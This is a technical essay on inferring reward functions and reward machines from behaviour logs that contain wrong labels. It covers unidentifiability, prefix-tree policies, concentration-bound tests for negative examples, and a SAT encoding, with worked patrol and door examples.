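# Inferring reward functions from behaviour data with wrong labels

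## Reward functions, reward machines and the kinds of wrong label

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to what an agent does, and the observer assumes that the agent maximises these numbers over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of an economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health researcher studying physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer recording expert pilots flying a helicopter. In each case, the data contain situations, choices and what came next, but not the reward, so the observer has to infer it.

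The log can also be wrong. A sensor misses an event, a rater clicks on the worse of two clips, or an analyst wrongly concludes from a handful of observations that an agent had switched goals. A method that treats every entry as true may then return the wrong reward or find none that fits.

### Policies, and why many rewards fit the same one

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. The agent's return is the discounted sum

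$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and an optimal policy makes the expected return as large as possible.

People and animals do not make the same choice every time, so much of the literature adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The optimal policy then has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp Q^*(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q^*(s,a')}$$

Here Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Better actions are more likely, but worse ones still happen. Economists explain the same variation with a model in which the agent always picks the option with the highest value, but each option's value includes a random shock that only the agent sees. Kang proves that, with the shocks suitably scaled, the two models give identical choice probabilities, so we cannot tell them apart from behaviour alone. An agent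 that turns left on some visits and right on others has therefore not supplied bad data, because both models predict this variation. An error arises only when someone misreads the variation.

Even behaviour data with no errors does not determine a unique reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example in which an agent moves from A to B and may do so because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

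Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes of unidentifiability. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so no observation can exclude it. Second, a reward's units and zero point are arbitrary, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The third cause matters much more than these two, and it is that the observed environment may never present a choice that would distinguish two rewards. In their grid example, an agent takes a shortest path to a cell x from wherever it starts. It may value x alone, or it may also put a smaller value on a cell y and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. If the walls were rearranged, the two hypotheses would predict different routes. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could set the environment's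 dynamics at will could recover any non-constant reward to precision ε, up to the choice of units and zero point, and that the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states.

A less obvious source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Along a trajectory the additions cancel in sequence: the first step contributes γΦ(s₁), the second takes it away again, and in the end only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot change where it started, so no course of action has become better or worse relative to another. With the entropy bonus the freedom is just as wide. Shehab and colleagues use the following result for tasks of fixed length T:

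$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a\mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

For any function ν that ends at zero, the formula gives a reward that makes the observed policy π optimal. The function ν is the value that the agent expects from each state onwards, so the agent's behaviour does not determine even how much value it expects. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that observations of a single agent's policy cannot fully identify its reward.

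Some ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data of the same sort. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise this ambiguity for demonstrations and for comparisons between behaviours. By their test, a data source is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that purpose. For example, someone who only wants an optimal policy can ignore potential shaping, because it never changes which policies are optimal.

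Ambiguity and error are different problems, although both lead to the wrong reward. In Amin and Singh's formulation, each experiment adds linear constraints, and the candidates are the rewards that satisfy all of them. If the data are correct, the true reward is always a candidate. A misread experiment can exclude it, and later correct experiments cannot restore it because they only add constraints.

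### Objectives that depend on history

So far the reward has depended only on the current step, but in many tasks it also depends on earlier steps. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. Entering the office gives a reward of 1 only if the robot has already been to the coffee machine. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) describe one route that earns this reward in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*. The robot starts at cell (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back, and goes down two cells to the office at (4,4). If it had gone straight down from (4,6), it would have made the same last move into the same cell but earned no reward.

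An agent that sees only part of its environment can also need memory. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) describes an example with three rooms off a hallway. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear in one of the other two, and the agent sees only the room it is in. It cannot see from the hallway whether there is a cookie, so it has to remember whether it pressed the button and which room it has already checked.

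A reward machine uses a finite-state machine to do this remembering. Its inputs are propositions, which are named high-level events or conditions, such as "in room A", that may or may not hold at each step. The machine's states are called nodes to distinguish them from the environment's states, and one node is the start node. For each combination of current node and proposition, a transition rule gives the next node and a reward rule gives a number. In a more general version, each node has a reward function over environment states and actions.

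*Reward Machines* also describes which rewards such a machine can express. One node is enough for any reward that ignores history. More nodes allow rewards that depend on history, as long as the relevant histories fall into finitely many patterns that regular expressions can describe. A reward machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot make the reward depend on exactly how many times an agent has visited a place. For rewards within these limits, the environment state and the node together contain all the information the agent needs, so ordinary methods for Markov decision processes apply to the pair.

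The agent chooses its actions based on both the state and the node, but the observer sees only the state and the propositions, so the observer has to infer the node.

### The patrol task

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses a patrol task as its running example. The environment is a 4 by 4 grid divided into four rooms, and each cell has the proposition of its room, A, B, C or D. The agent moves in the four compass directions, with a small chance of slipping into a neighbouring cell. It must visit the rooms repeatedly in the order A, B, C, D.

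Four nodes are enough. From the start node u0, proposition A leads to u1. From u1, B leads to u2, and from u2, C leads to u3. From u3, D leads back to u0 and pays 1. Every other proposition leaves the machine where it is, and every other transition pays 0. Suppose that the agent walks through three cells of room A, then one of B, then one of C:

| Cell | Proposition | Node before | Node after | Reward |
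|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | u0 | u1 | 0 |
| a2 | A | u1 | u1 | 0 |
| a3 | A | u1 | u1 | 0 |
| b4 | B | u1 | u2 | 0 |
| c1 | C | u2 | u3 | 0 |

The nodes in order are u0, u1, u1, u1, u2, u3. (The paper's list omits one u1.) If the agent now enters room D, the machine gives a reward of 1 and returns to u0.

A prefix, such as AAABC, is the sequence of propositions from the start up to some step. AAABC and ABC both end at u3, since time spent in room A makes no difference, while AB ends at u2. If an agent reaches C and then slips back into B, its prefix is ABCB and its machine is still at u3. The agent therefore heads for C after AB and for D after ABCB, even from the same cell of room B. An observer can see this difference in behaviour without seeing the node.

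Such a pair is a negative example, meaning two prefixes that an observer judges to lead to different nodes because the agent acts differently after them. The inference is sound when the action probabilities differ, because the prefix can affect the agent's choice in a given cell only through the node. Matching action probabilities do not show that two prefixes lead to the same node, since the agent may behave the same way at different nodes.

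A SAT solver can find a machine that respects all the negative examples. SAT is the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy every one of a set of logical constraints. For example, the constraints "x or y", "not x", and "not y, or z" have exactly one solution, in which x is false and y and z are true. If the third constraint is changed to "not y", there is no solution, because x and y must both be false and the first constraint requires at least one of them to be true. In the method of Shehab and colleagues, each variable represents whether a certain proposition leads from one given node to another, and each negative example adds the constraint that its two prefixes end at different nodes. Plain SAT cannot discount a constraint that rests on a mistake, but weighted MAX-SAT can, because it lets the solver break some constraints for a stated penalty.

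### Four places where a label can be wrong

Here, a label is any reading or judgement that somebody attaches to raw behaviour and that the inference treats as correct. In the patrol example, the negative examples and the letters A to D are all labels. Other methods use recorded rewards or people's preferences as labels. Any of these can be wrong, and each kind of wrong label harms the inference differently.

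A wrong pair is a negative example whose two prefixes actually lead to the same node, known in the literature as a false positive. ABC and AAABC would be such a pair. Suppose that in some cell of room C two moves are equally good ways towards D, the agent picks each half the time, and the log holds five visits to that cell after each prefix. The agent goes left four times after ABC and once after AAABC. Chance alone produces a gap of three or more in about 11 per cent of such comparisons. An analyst who mistakes the gap for a change of behaviour records that the two prefixes lead to different nodes, which is inconsistent with every correct machine for the patrol.

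The propositions themselves may be misread. Parać and colleagues object that earlier methods for learning reward machines assumed perfect detection of events, which robot sensors seldom achieve. Suppose the patrol robot's sensor reports A when the robot has entered B. The prefix AAABC is then logged as AAAAC, which takes the correct machine only as far as u1, because C has no effect there. The real agent is at u3 and heads for D, so in the log it appears to head for D without having left the first stage. If the sensor had instead misread the third A as B, the log would hold AABBC, which still ends at u3, and the error would have done no harm. The damage therefore depends on which events are misread, and the share of misread events is a poor guide to it.

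Some methods learn from recorded outcomes, which can be wrong. Parać and colleagues sort episodes into those that reached the goal, those that hit a dead end and those still incomplete. If the coffee robot makes its delivery but the episode is tagged as a dead end, a learner that trusts the tag must find a machine in which coffee followed by office means failure, while every correctly tagged delivery requires the opposite. Parać and colleagues allow for unreliable sensors but assume that the success and failure tags are exact, so they do not address this case. A misrecorded number does similar harm. If the log shows 0 when the patrol robot completes its round, it no longer marks the one step that distinguishes the task from aimless walking.

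A wrong preference label reverses the order of two behaviours. For example, a rater compares a patrol that runs A, B, C, D and earns 1 with a patrol that runs A, B, C and then turns back into B. The rater means to choose the first but clicks on the second. Skalse and colleagues model comparison data as an ordering of behaviours by their return, so in their model the click means that turning back earns more than finishing. If another rater labels the same pair correctly, no reward function fits both labels.

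Any of these errors can be random or systematic. A random error strikes with some fixed probability, whatever the behaviour behind the label. A systematic error depends on the behaviour or its circumstances and goes the same way each time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has both in view where it notes that real demonstrations are noisy and that the features an analyst records always miss something the expert cared about. The practical difference shows when the log grows. With five hundred visits after each prefix in place of five, a split of four to one against one to four would practically never come from chance. No number of visits corrects an error that recurs on every visit, and a larger log only makes the wrong conclusion look better supported. An invented case of each, from the patrol and coffee tasks:

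| Label | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prefixes | A few visits happen to split unevenly | The agent moves differently after long prefixes because its battery is low, and the log has no battery reading |
| Proposition | The sensor misses one entry into B in fifty, at any door | The sensor misses every entry into B through the unlit door |
| Reward or success tag | The logger now and then drops a reward | The logger stops a step early, so slow deliveries all count as failures |
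| Preference | A tired rater clicks on the wrong clip | Raters favour the longer clip, whatever happens in it |

The battery case is less clear-cut because the agent really does act differently after the long prefix. A machine with extra nodes for a low battery would fit the log better than the four-node patrol machine. Those nodes are a mistake if the observer wants to recover only the patrol task, but they may well be right if the observer wants to account for everything that motivates the agent.

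## How behaviour is turned into labelled pairs, and where errors enter

Sensors record the propositions in a log and raters provide the preferences, but the observer has to compute negative examples from the agent's actions because nobody observes them. Some of the resulting pairs are wrong because the log is short, and others because the log omits something that influenced the agent.

### The prefix tree policy and the separation lemma

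The agent's action probabilities are π(a|s,u) for state s and node u, and the observer sees the prefix, written σ, in place of u. Shehab and colleagues therefore describe behaviour with a prefix tree policy, which gives the probability of each action for each combination of state and prefix:

$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a\mid s,\sigma) = \pi(a\mid s,u(\sigma))$$

Here u(σ) is the node the machine reaches from the start after reading σ. The prefixes form a tree because each one can continue with any proposition the environment allows next. A state appears only with prefixes that end in its own proposition. In the patrol task, the observer can therefore compare AB with ABCB in the cells of room B, but cannot compare AB with ABC in any cell.

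The rule behind negative examples, called the separation lemma, follows from this formula. If two prefixes lead to the same node, the right-hand side is the same for both, so their action probabilities must agree in every state and for every action. A difference in even one action probability therefore shows that the two prefixes lead to different nodes.

The lemma does not assume that the agent chooses well. Shehab and colleagues note that their method assumes optimality only at the end, when it works out the numerical rewards. A patrol robot that chooses badly still gives valid pairs, as long as its mistakes depend only on its cell and its node.

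The lemma also works without known propositions. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) apply it to sequences of raw states in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, and use the solver to find which cells share a proposition. This produces a very large number of pairs. On the patrol grid, prefixes of up to six propositions give 168,341 negative examples, and histories of up to nine raw states give more than 414 million.

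### Why matching behaviour proves nothing

The converse of the lemma does not hold, as a block-stacking task in the 2025 paper shows. A robot moves three blocks among three piles. It should build one configuration and then a second, without building a forbidden one on the way. If it succeeds, the machine enters a node that gives a reward of 1 on every later step. If it builds the forbidden configuration, it receives a reward of 0.2 once, and the machine enters a node that gives 0 on every later step.

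In both of these final nodes, nothing the robot does can change its future reward, so it maximises only the entropy bonus, by choosing all its moves with equal probability. An observer sees the same random moves after success as after failure, and no amount of data can distinguish the two.

A difference can also go unnoticed in a finite log if the agent acts differently only in a cell it seldom visits, or if the probabilities differ by only a few percentage points. Shehab and colleagues therefore add a constraint only when they find a difference.

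### From counts to accepted pairs

When the observer has demonstrations but not the policy itself, the natural estimate is a ratio of counts:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s,\sigma) = \frac{\text{visits to } s \text{ after } \sigma \text{ in which the agent chose } a}{\text{all visits to } s \text{ after } \sigma}$$

The length of a prefix fixes the step at which it occurs, so one demonstration can visit a given state after a given prefix at most once, unless the observer merges repeated letters. Without such merging, a hundred visits require at least a hundred demonstrations, or about a hundred thousand if only one demonstration in a thousand passes through that state with that prefix.

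Two samples from the same policy will rarely give exactly equal frequencies. If the observer applied the lemma directly to the estimates, nearly every pair would become a negative example, so the observer needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. Shehab and colleagues measure differences by the L1 distance, which is the sum over actions of the absolute difference in probability. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no action in common. They then use a bound that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. With n visits and |A| actions, the L1 distance between the estimate and the true policy exceeds ε with probability at most

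$$\delta = (2^{|A|}-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

The bound comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, to each set of actions. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of actions, so an error of at least ε requires some set whose observed frequency is too high by at least ε/2. For any one set, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−nε²/2). Adding up this limit over 2^|A| − 2 sets gives the formula. The empty set and the full set are left out because their frequencies are always exactly right.

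*On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) uses a different method to derive the same exponential term, for the amount by which the error exceeds its average, and describes the term as near-optimal. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) tightens the bound for distributions with many possible outcomes. All these results assume that the n observations are independent draws from one distribution.

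The test sets ε to half the observed gap between the two estimates. It computes δ₁ from the number of visits after the first prefix and δ₂ from the number after the second. It accepts the pair as a negative example if, in at least one state, δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ α, a threshold the observer chooses.

In an invented example, the robot has four possible moves in one cell of room B. After AB, it goes down in 70 per cent of its visits and makes each of the other three moves in 10 per cent. After ABCB, it goes down in 20 per cent, left in 60 per cent, and makes each of the other two moves in 10 per cent. The gap is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so ε is 0.5. With 50 visits after each prefix, each δ is about 0.027 and the sum is 0.054, so at α = 0.001 the test rejects the pair. With 100 visits after each prefix, the sum is about 0.0001 and the test accepts the pair.

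For equal numbers of visits and a gap g, the condition becomes

$$n \ge \frac{8}{g^2}\,\ln\frac{2(2^{|A|}-2)}{\alpha}$$

At α = 0.001 the test therefore needs the following numbers of visits to each history:

| Actions | Gap 2.0 | Gap 1.0 | Gap 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 82 | 512 |
| 25 | 50 | 200 | 1,247 |

The required number of visits depends much more on the size of the gap than on the number of actions. Going from 4 to 25 actions multiplies the number of sets by more than two million, but the required number of visits rises only by a factor of about 2.4, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of sets. The rarer of the two histories usually determines whether there is enough data. With four actions and a gap of 1.0, even unlimited visits after one history only lower the number required after the other from 82 to 77.

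The split from the previous section, four left turns in five visits against one in five, is a gap of 1.2. With five visits on each side, δ₁ + δ₂ is about 11. This sum is an upper bound on a probability, so a value above 1 is uninformative, and the test rejects the pair. The test would need 57 visits on each side to accept a gap of that size.

### Why the test is sound for one comparison

Suppose that the two prefixes lead to the same node, so that both estimates come from the same true policy π. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two estimates is at most the sum of their distances from π:

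$$\lVert\hat\pi_1-\hat\pi_2\rVert_1 \le \lVert\hat\pi_1-\pi\rVert_1 + \lVert\pi-\hat\pi_2\rVert_1$$

If the left-hand side is 2ε, at least one estimate is wrong by ε or more. The probability of this is at most δ₁ + δ₂.

The argument is incomplete because the bound holds for an ε chosen in advance, but the test computes ε from the data. A fixed threshold solves this. For given numbers of visits, δ₁ + δ₂ falls as ε rises, so the sum equals α at a single value ε*, which does not depend on which actions the agent took. The test accepts a pair exactly when half the observed gap is at least ε*. When the two policies are equal, acceptance therefore requires an error of at least ε* in one of the estimates, which has probability at most α.

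Shehab and colleagues describe 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ as a lower bound on the probability that the two confidence intervals overlap. Strictly, it is a lower bound on the probability that both intervals contain their true policies. The probability that the pair is correct is a different quantity, because it depends on how common equal policies are among the pairs the observer tests.

### Many comparisons, and what α does not measure

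The guarantee covers one comparison, but a log with P prefixes has P(P − 1)/2 pairs. A pair counts as a negative example if it passes the test in any state that its two prefixes share. If the observer runs 100,000 tests on equal policies at α = 0.001, up to 100 will be false alarms on average.

The errors can also come in groups. If the sample after AAABC is very unrepresentative, it will differ from the sample after every other prefix that leads to u3, producing many wrong pairs that seem to confirm one another.

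The share of accepted pairs that are wrong depends on the number of correct pairs as well as on α. If the 100,000 tests produce 100 wrong pairs and the log also yields 900 correct ones, 10 per cent of the accepted pairs are wrong. With 9,900 correct pairs and the same α, the share is 1 per cent. Shehab and colleagues report this share as the "false positive rate", a term statisticians usually use for the share of truly equal pairs that a test accepts.

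To account for the number of tests, an observer can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by that number. For a million tests with four actions and a gap of 1.0, the required number of visits rises from 82 to 193. The increase is modest, but it excludes correct pairs with fewer visits, so the learner loses the constraints they would have supplied.

In fact the test is much stricter than α suggests. The triangle inequality allows for the worst case, in which one estimate accounts for half the gap or more, and the test then charges for that error in each estimate separately. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two estimates gives a better bound. With equal visits and equal policies, a gap of g or more has probability at most

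$$(2^{|A|}-2)\,e^{-ng^2/4}$$

The exponent is twice as large as the one in the test. When the test only just accepts a pair, this bound is α²/(4(2^|A| − 2)). For α = 0.001, that is about 2 in 100 million with four actions and less than 1 in 100 trillion with 25.

With four actions, 400 million tests on equal policies would produce at most about seven chance errors on average, and an observer who compares raw state histories could plausibly run that many tests. With 25 actions, chance errors should almost never happen. Yet Shehab and colleagues found wrong pairs in a robot-arm experiment with 25 actions, at α = 0.001 and at stricter settings. If the recorded choices were independent draws, as the bound assumes, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and it is more likely that the action frequencies really differed for some reason other than the node.

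### Errors that more data do not cure

A hidden influence can make the agent's true action frequencies differ after two prefixes that lead to the same node. The observed gap between those frequencies then converges to a positive value as the log grows, and with enough visits the test accepts the wrong pair.

A coarse description of the state can make a demonstrator appear to act differently in the same state. For the robot arm, Shehab and colleagues divided the joint angles into bins of 10 degrees and the angular velocities into bins of 0.25 radians per second, which gave about 17.4 million states. Suppose the arm tends to enter a bin near one edge after one prefix and near the opposite edge after another. A controller that reacts to the exact angle will then apply different torques after the two prefixes, although the observer records the same state. Shehab and colleagues prevented this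 in their simulation by always sampling the action as if the arm were at the centre of its bin, but a human demonstrator's choices would vary within the bin. Finer bins would reduce the problem but leave fewer visits to each state, since halving the width of every bin in four dimensions makes sixteen times as many states.

The state can also omit a fact that affects what the agent does. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. It earns its reward for sitting down after reaching the toilet, so a reward machine needs only two nodes, one for before the toilet and one for after. The agent perceives only which area it is in. In the corridor, it heads for the locked door if it has the key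 and for the key if it doesn't. An observer who logs only the area will accept these two histories as a negative example, a pair that belongs to different nodes, although both belong to the first node.

If the state recorded whether the agent had the key, the observer would be comparing two different states and would draw no conclusion. Wu and colleagues handle this by inferring a second machine, which they call a transition machine, to track the hidden facts that determine where an action leads. They can separate the two machines because their data include the reward and the next observation at every step. In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues also give partial observation and task structure as two reasons an agent needs memory, but they leave handling both together to future work. An observer cannot tell from action frequencies alone which of these reasons an accepted pair reflects.

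Missing propositions cause a related problem. Suppose that the log of the coffee robot has no label for the coffee machine. The same recorded prefix can then end at either of two nodes, one with coffee and one without, and the observed frequencies are a mixture:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s,\sigma) \;\to\; \sum_u P(u\mid s,\sigma)\,\pi(a\mid s,u)$$

The robot is more likely to have its coffee after ten steps in the corridor than after three, so the share of visits in which it heads for the office rises with prefix length. With enough data, the observer will accept a negative example for almost any two lengths. The learner would then need a separate node for each length, although the task has only two stages before delivery. Using raw states as the history avoids this error, because the coffee machine's cell appears in the record whether or not anyone labelled it. However, each exact history is then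 much rarer, and the 2026 method assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly. Its robustness to finite data remains an open question. A later section covers labels that are present but misread.

A demonstrator who changes goals also produces mixtures. For example, a guard might patrol A, B, C, D in the morning and D, C, B, A in the afternoon, with both shifts recorded in one log. On the morning task, the prefixes A and DA both lead to u1. After A alone, the guard heads for B on morning shifts and for D on afternoon shifts. After DA, almost all the visits come from mornings, because an afternoon guard who has been in D heads for C and enters A only by slipping. If the guard's directions split 50–50 after A and 95–5 after DA, the gap is 0.9, and about a hundred visits to each history are enough for acceptance. Adding nodes does not fix this properly, because the machine changes node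 only when it reads a proposition, and no proposition marks the change of shift.

Systematic mistakes do not cause wrong pairs if they depend only on the state and the node. A guard who always takes the wrong door out of one particular cell does so after every prefix that leads to the same node. But a guard who forgets after a long detour that he has already been to C goes back to C after a long prefix and on to D after a short one, so the observer wrongly concludes that the task distinguishes the two prefixes.

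Repeated choices by the same person can also distort the test's result. Suppose ten people give 50 demonstrations each, and each person picks one of two equally good routes and always takes it. The log has 500 visits but only ten independent choices of route. If the people who prefer the left-hand route also happen to linger in room A, the frequencies after AAABC and ABC will differ, and the formula will treat the difference as if it came from 500 independent decisions.

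An observer can check for some of these problems without knowing the true machine. A prefix always leads to the same node, so the action frequencies that follow it in a given state should not differ between two parts of the log. If a test finds that the frequencies after ABC differ between morning and afternoon, or between demonstrators, something missing from the log is affecting behaviour. The test will not detect an influence that affects both parts equally, such as a state description that is too coarse throughout.

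## The exact logical encoding, and what one wrong label does to it

Shehab and colleagues give the observer's list of negative examples to a SAT solver, which accepts only machines consistent with every pair on the list. If all the pairs are correct and the prefixes are long enough, the machine it finds is provably equivalent to the true one, but a single wrong pair excludes the true machine.

### A machine written as true/false variables

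Suppose that the machine has n nodes and that node 1 is the start. For every two nodes i and j and every proposition k, the encoding has one variable:

$$b_{ikj} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if proposition } k \text{ leads from node } i \text{ to node } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Four nodes and four propositions give 64 variables. Most ways of setting them do not describe a machine, so the encoding adds two rules. Determinism prevents a proposition from leading from one node to two different nodes, and full specification requires it to lead somewhere from each node. Each of the 16 combinations of node and proposition then has exactly one destination, which leaves 4^16 possible machines, or about 4.3 billion.

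A further rule, called non-stuttering, is optional. If a proposition leads into a node, repeating it leaves the machine there:

$$b_{ikj} = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; b_{jkj} = 1$$

This suits tasks such as the patrol, where it makes no difference how long the agent stays in a room. It cuts the number of possible machines from 4.3 billion to about 2.8 million. The observer must know in advance that the task has this property, and some tasks don't. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that must stop at certain intersections for exactly one time unit. A second stop in a row breaks the traffic rules and takes the machine to a dead end, so no non-stuttering machine can represent the task.

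The negative examples supply the remaining constraints. Let e₁ be a column of n numbers with a 1 for the start node and 0 elsewhere, and let M_k be the table that has a 1 in row j and column i when proposition k leads from i to j. Multiplying e₁ by the table for each proposition in turn gives a column with a single 1, at the node where the prefix ends. For the patrol pair AB and ABCB, the constraint is

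$$(M_B M_A e_1) \wedge (M_B M_C M_B M_A e_1) = 0$$

where ∧ compares the columns entry by entry. No node may have a 1 in both.

The encoding never requires two prefixes to share a node, because matching behaviour does not show that they do. A machine with a separate node for every prefix would therefore satisfy any list of correct pairs, but it would only reproduce the log without representing the task. To avoid this, the search starts with the smallest machines.

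### Adding nodes and recovering the rewards

The search begins with n = 1 and adds a node each time the solver finds no solution, up to a limit u_max that the observer sets. One node is not enough if there is any negative example. If every pair is correct, the true machine satisfies all the constraints, so the search stops at its size or earlier.

The solution gives the nodes and transitions but no rewards. To find the rewards, Shehab and colleagues combine each environment state s with each node u and give the combination the action probabilities observed after any prefix that leads there. It doesn't matter which prefix they use, because two prefixes with different probabilities in that state would be a negative example and could not share the node. What remains is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the rewards must satisfy

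$$\log \pi(a\mid s,u) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,r(u,L(s')) + \gamma\,\nu(s',u')\,\big] - \nu(s,u)$$

Here L(s′) is the proposition of the next state, u′ is the node it leads to, and ν is again the expected value, now for each pair of state and node. The equations are linear in the unknowns r and ν. The patrol machine has only 16 unknown rewards, one for each pair of node and proposition.

This last step requires the environment's transition probabilities, which the search for nodes did not use. Potential shaping, here with a potential that depends on the node, also leaves the rewards ambiguous, so the step may not recover the original reward values even when the nodes are correct.

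### How long the prefixes have to be

Prefixes can be arbitrarily long, so the observer has to stop listing pairs at some length. Shehab and colleagues prove that prefixes of length |S|·u_max² are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states, if the true machine has at most u_max nodes and the observer knows the agent's exact action probabilities up to that length. The recovered machine is then policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that in the given environment, the optimal policies for the two machines have the same action probabilities after every prefix.

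The proof is by contradiction. If a learned machine respects every pair up to this length but fails on a longer one, then it sends two prefixes σ and σ′ to the same node, although the agent acts differently after them in some state s. Running the true machine and the learned machine side by side along σ gives a combination of environment state, true node and learned node at each step. At most |S|·u_max² such combinations exist, so if σ is longer than that, some combination occurs twice. Cutting out the steps between the two occurrences leaves a shorter prefix that is still possible in the environment and ends in the same combination. Repeating the cut brings σ within the limit, and the same procedure shortens σ′.

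The two shortened prefixes still end in state s and at their original true nodes, so the agent still acts differently after them, and they form a negative example that was already on the list. But they also end at their original learned node, which is the same for both, so the learned machine breaks a constraint it was supposed to satisfy.

A machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one can have a different number of nodes. In the block-stacking task, the true machine has four nodes, but the solver finds a three-node machine that merges the two final nodes, where the robot moves at random.

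### The patrol with exact policies

For the patrol, with 16 cells and a limit of four nodes, the theorem gives a prefix length of 256, but Shehab and colleagues needed only 6. To find every solution, they added a constraint after each one that the next must differ. The solver found six. All six are the true machine and differ only in how the three nodes other than the start are named, which can be done in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways.

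| Task | Longest prefix | Negative examples | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, with non-stuttering | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Patrol, without non-stuttering | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 s |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |

Non-stuttering shortens the list because pairs that differ only in repeated letters become equivalent, so the observer can keep only the shortest of them. This makes the solver run about nine times faster. Shehab and colleagues report a much larger saving in the time needed to write the constraints into the solver.

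The hallway version uses a 3 by 3 grid in which the agent crosses a hallway cell, labelled H, between rooms. The shortest prefix that leads to u3 is AHBHC instead of ABC, so the observer needs longer prefixes even though the grid is smaller.

An observer with exact policies can therefore sometimes stop well before the theoretical length. In the patrol, three nodes cannot satisfy all the pairs and the limit is four, so the true machine has exactly four nodes and must be among the six solutions. All six are renamings of one machine, so that machine is the true one. If the search had stopped below the limit, a single solution might not be the true machine, which could be larger, as it is in the block-stacking task. The reasoning also fails if the list contains a wrong pair, because the true machine is then not among the solutions.

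### One wrong pair in a two-node machine

In an invented example, a robot in a hall leaves at each step through door a or door b and then returns. Its machine has two nodes and records only whether the robot has ever used door a. The prefix b leaves the machine at the start node, while a, ab and ba all lead to the other node.

The propositions here belong to transitions, as in the work of Xu and colleagues, so the observer can compare prefixes with different last letters, such as a and b. This was not possible in the patrol.

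Suppose the observer has found three correct pairs, {b, a}, {b, ab} and {b, ba}, and knows that the task is non-stuttering. No non-stuttering machine with one node satisfies all three pairs. Of the nine non-stuttering machines with two nodes and two propositions, only the true one does.

Now we add the wrong pair {a, ba}. Let x be the node after a, y the node after b, and z the node after ba. The pair {b, a} requires x and y to differ, {b, ba} requires y and z to differ, and {a, ba} requires x and z to differ. Satisfying all three pairs therefore takes at least three nodes.

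With exactly three nodes, the start would have to be x, y or z, and each choice fails:

- If the start is x, then a leaves the machine at the start. The prefix ab therefore ends where b ends, which {b, ab} forbids.
- If the start is y, then b leaves the machine at the start. The prefix ba therefore ends where a ends, which {a, ba} forbids.
- If the start is z, then a leads from y into the start. By non-stuttering, a must also leave the machine at the start, so a and ba end at the same node, which {a, ba} forbids.

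The start must therefore be a fourth node, and four are enough:

| Node | Next node after a | Next node after b |
|---|---|---|
| start | x | y |
| x | x | x |
| y | z | y |
| z | z | z |

One wrong pair has doubled the size of the machine. The new machine distinguishes a robot that used door a first from one that used door b first and door a later, although the order doesn't affect the robot's reward. Nothing in the output indicates an error, because the solver fails at one, two and three nodes and succeeds at four, as it would for a task that really had four stages.

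The wrong pair {a, ba} forces a fourth node only in combination with the correct pair {b, ba}. With clean data, {b, ba} is redundant, because the other two correct pairs already identify the true machine. Once {a, ba} is added, removing {b, ba} would allow a three-node machine. The result also depends on non-stuttering. Without it, door a could lead from y back to the start, and three nodes would be enough.

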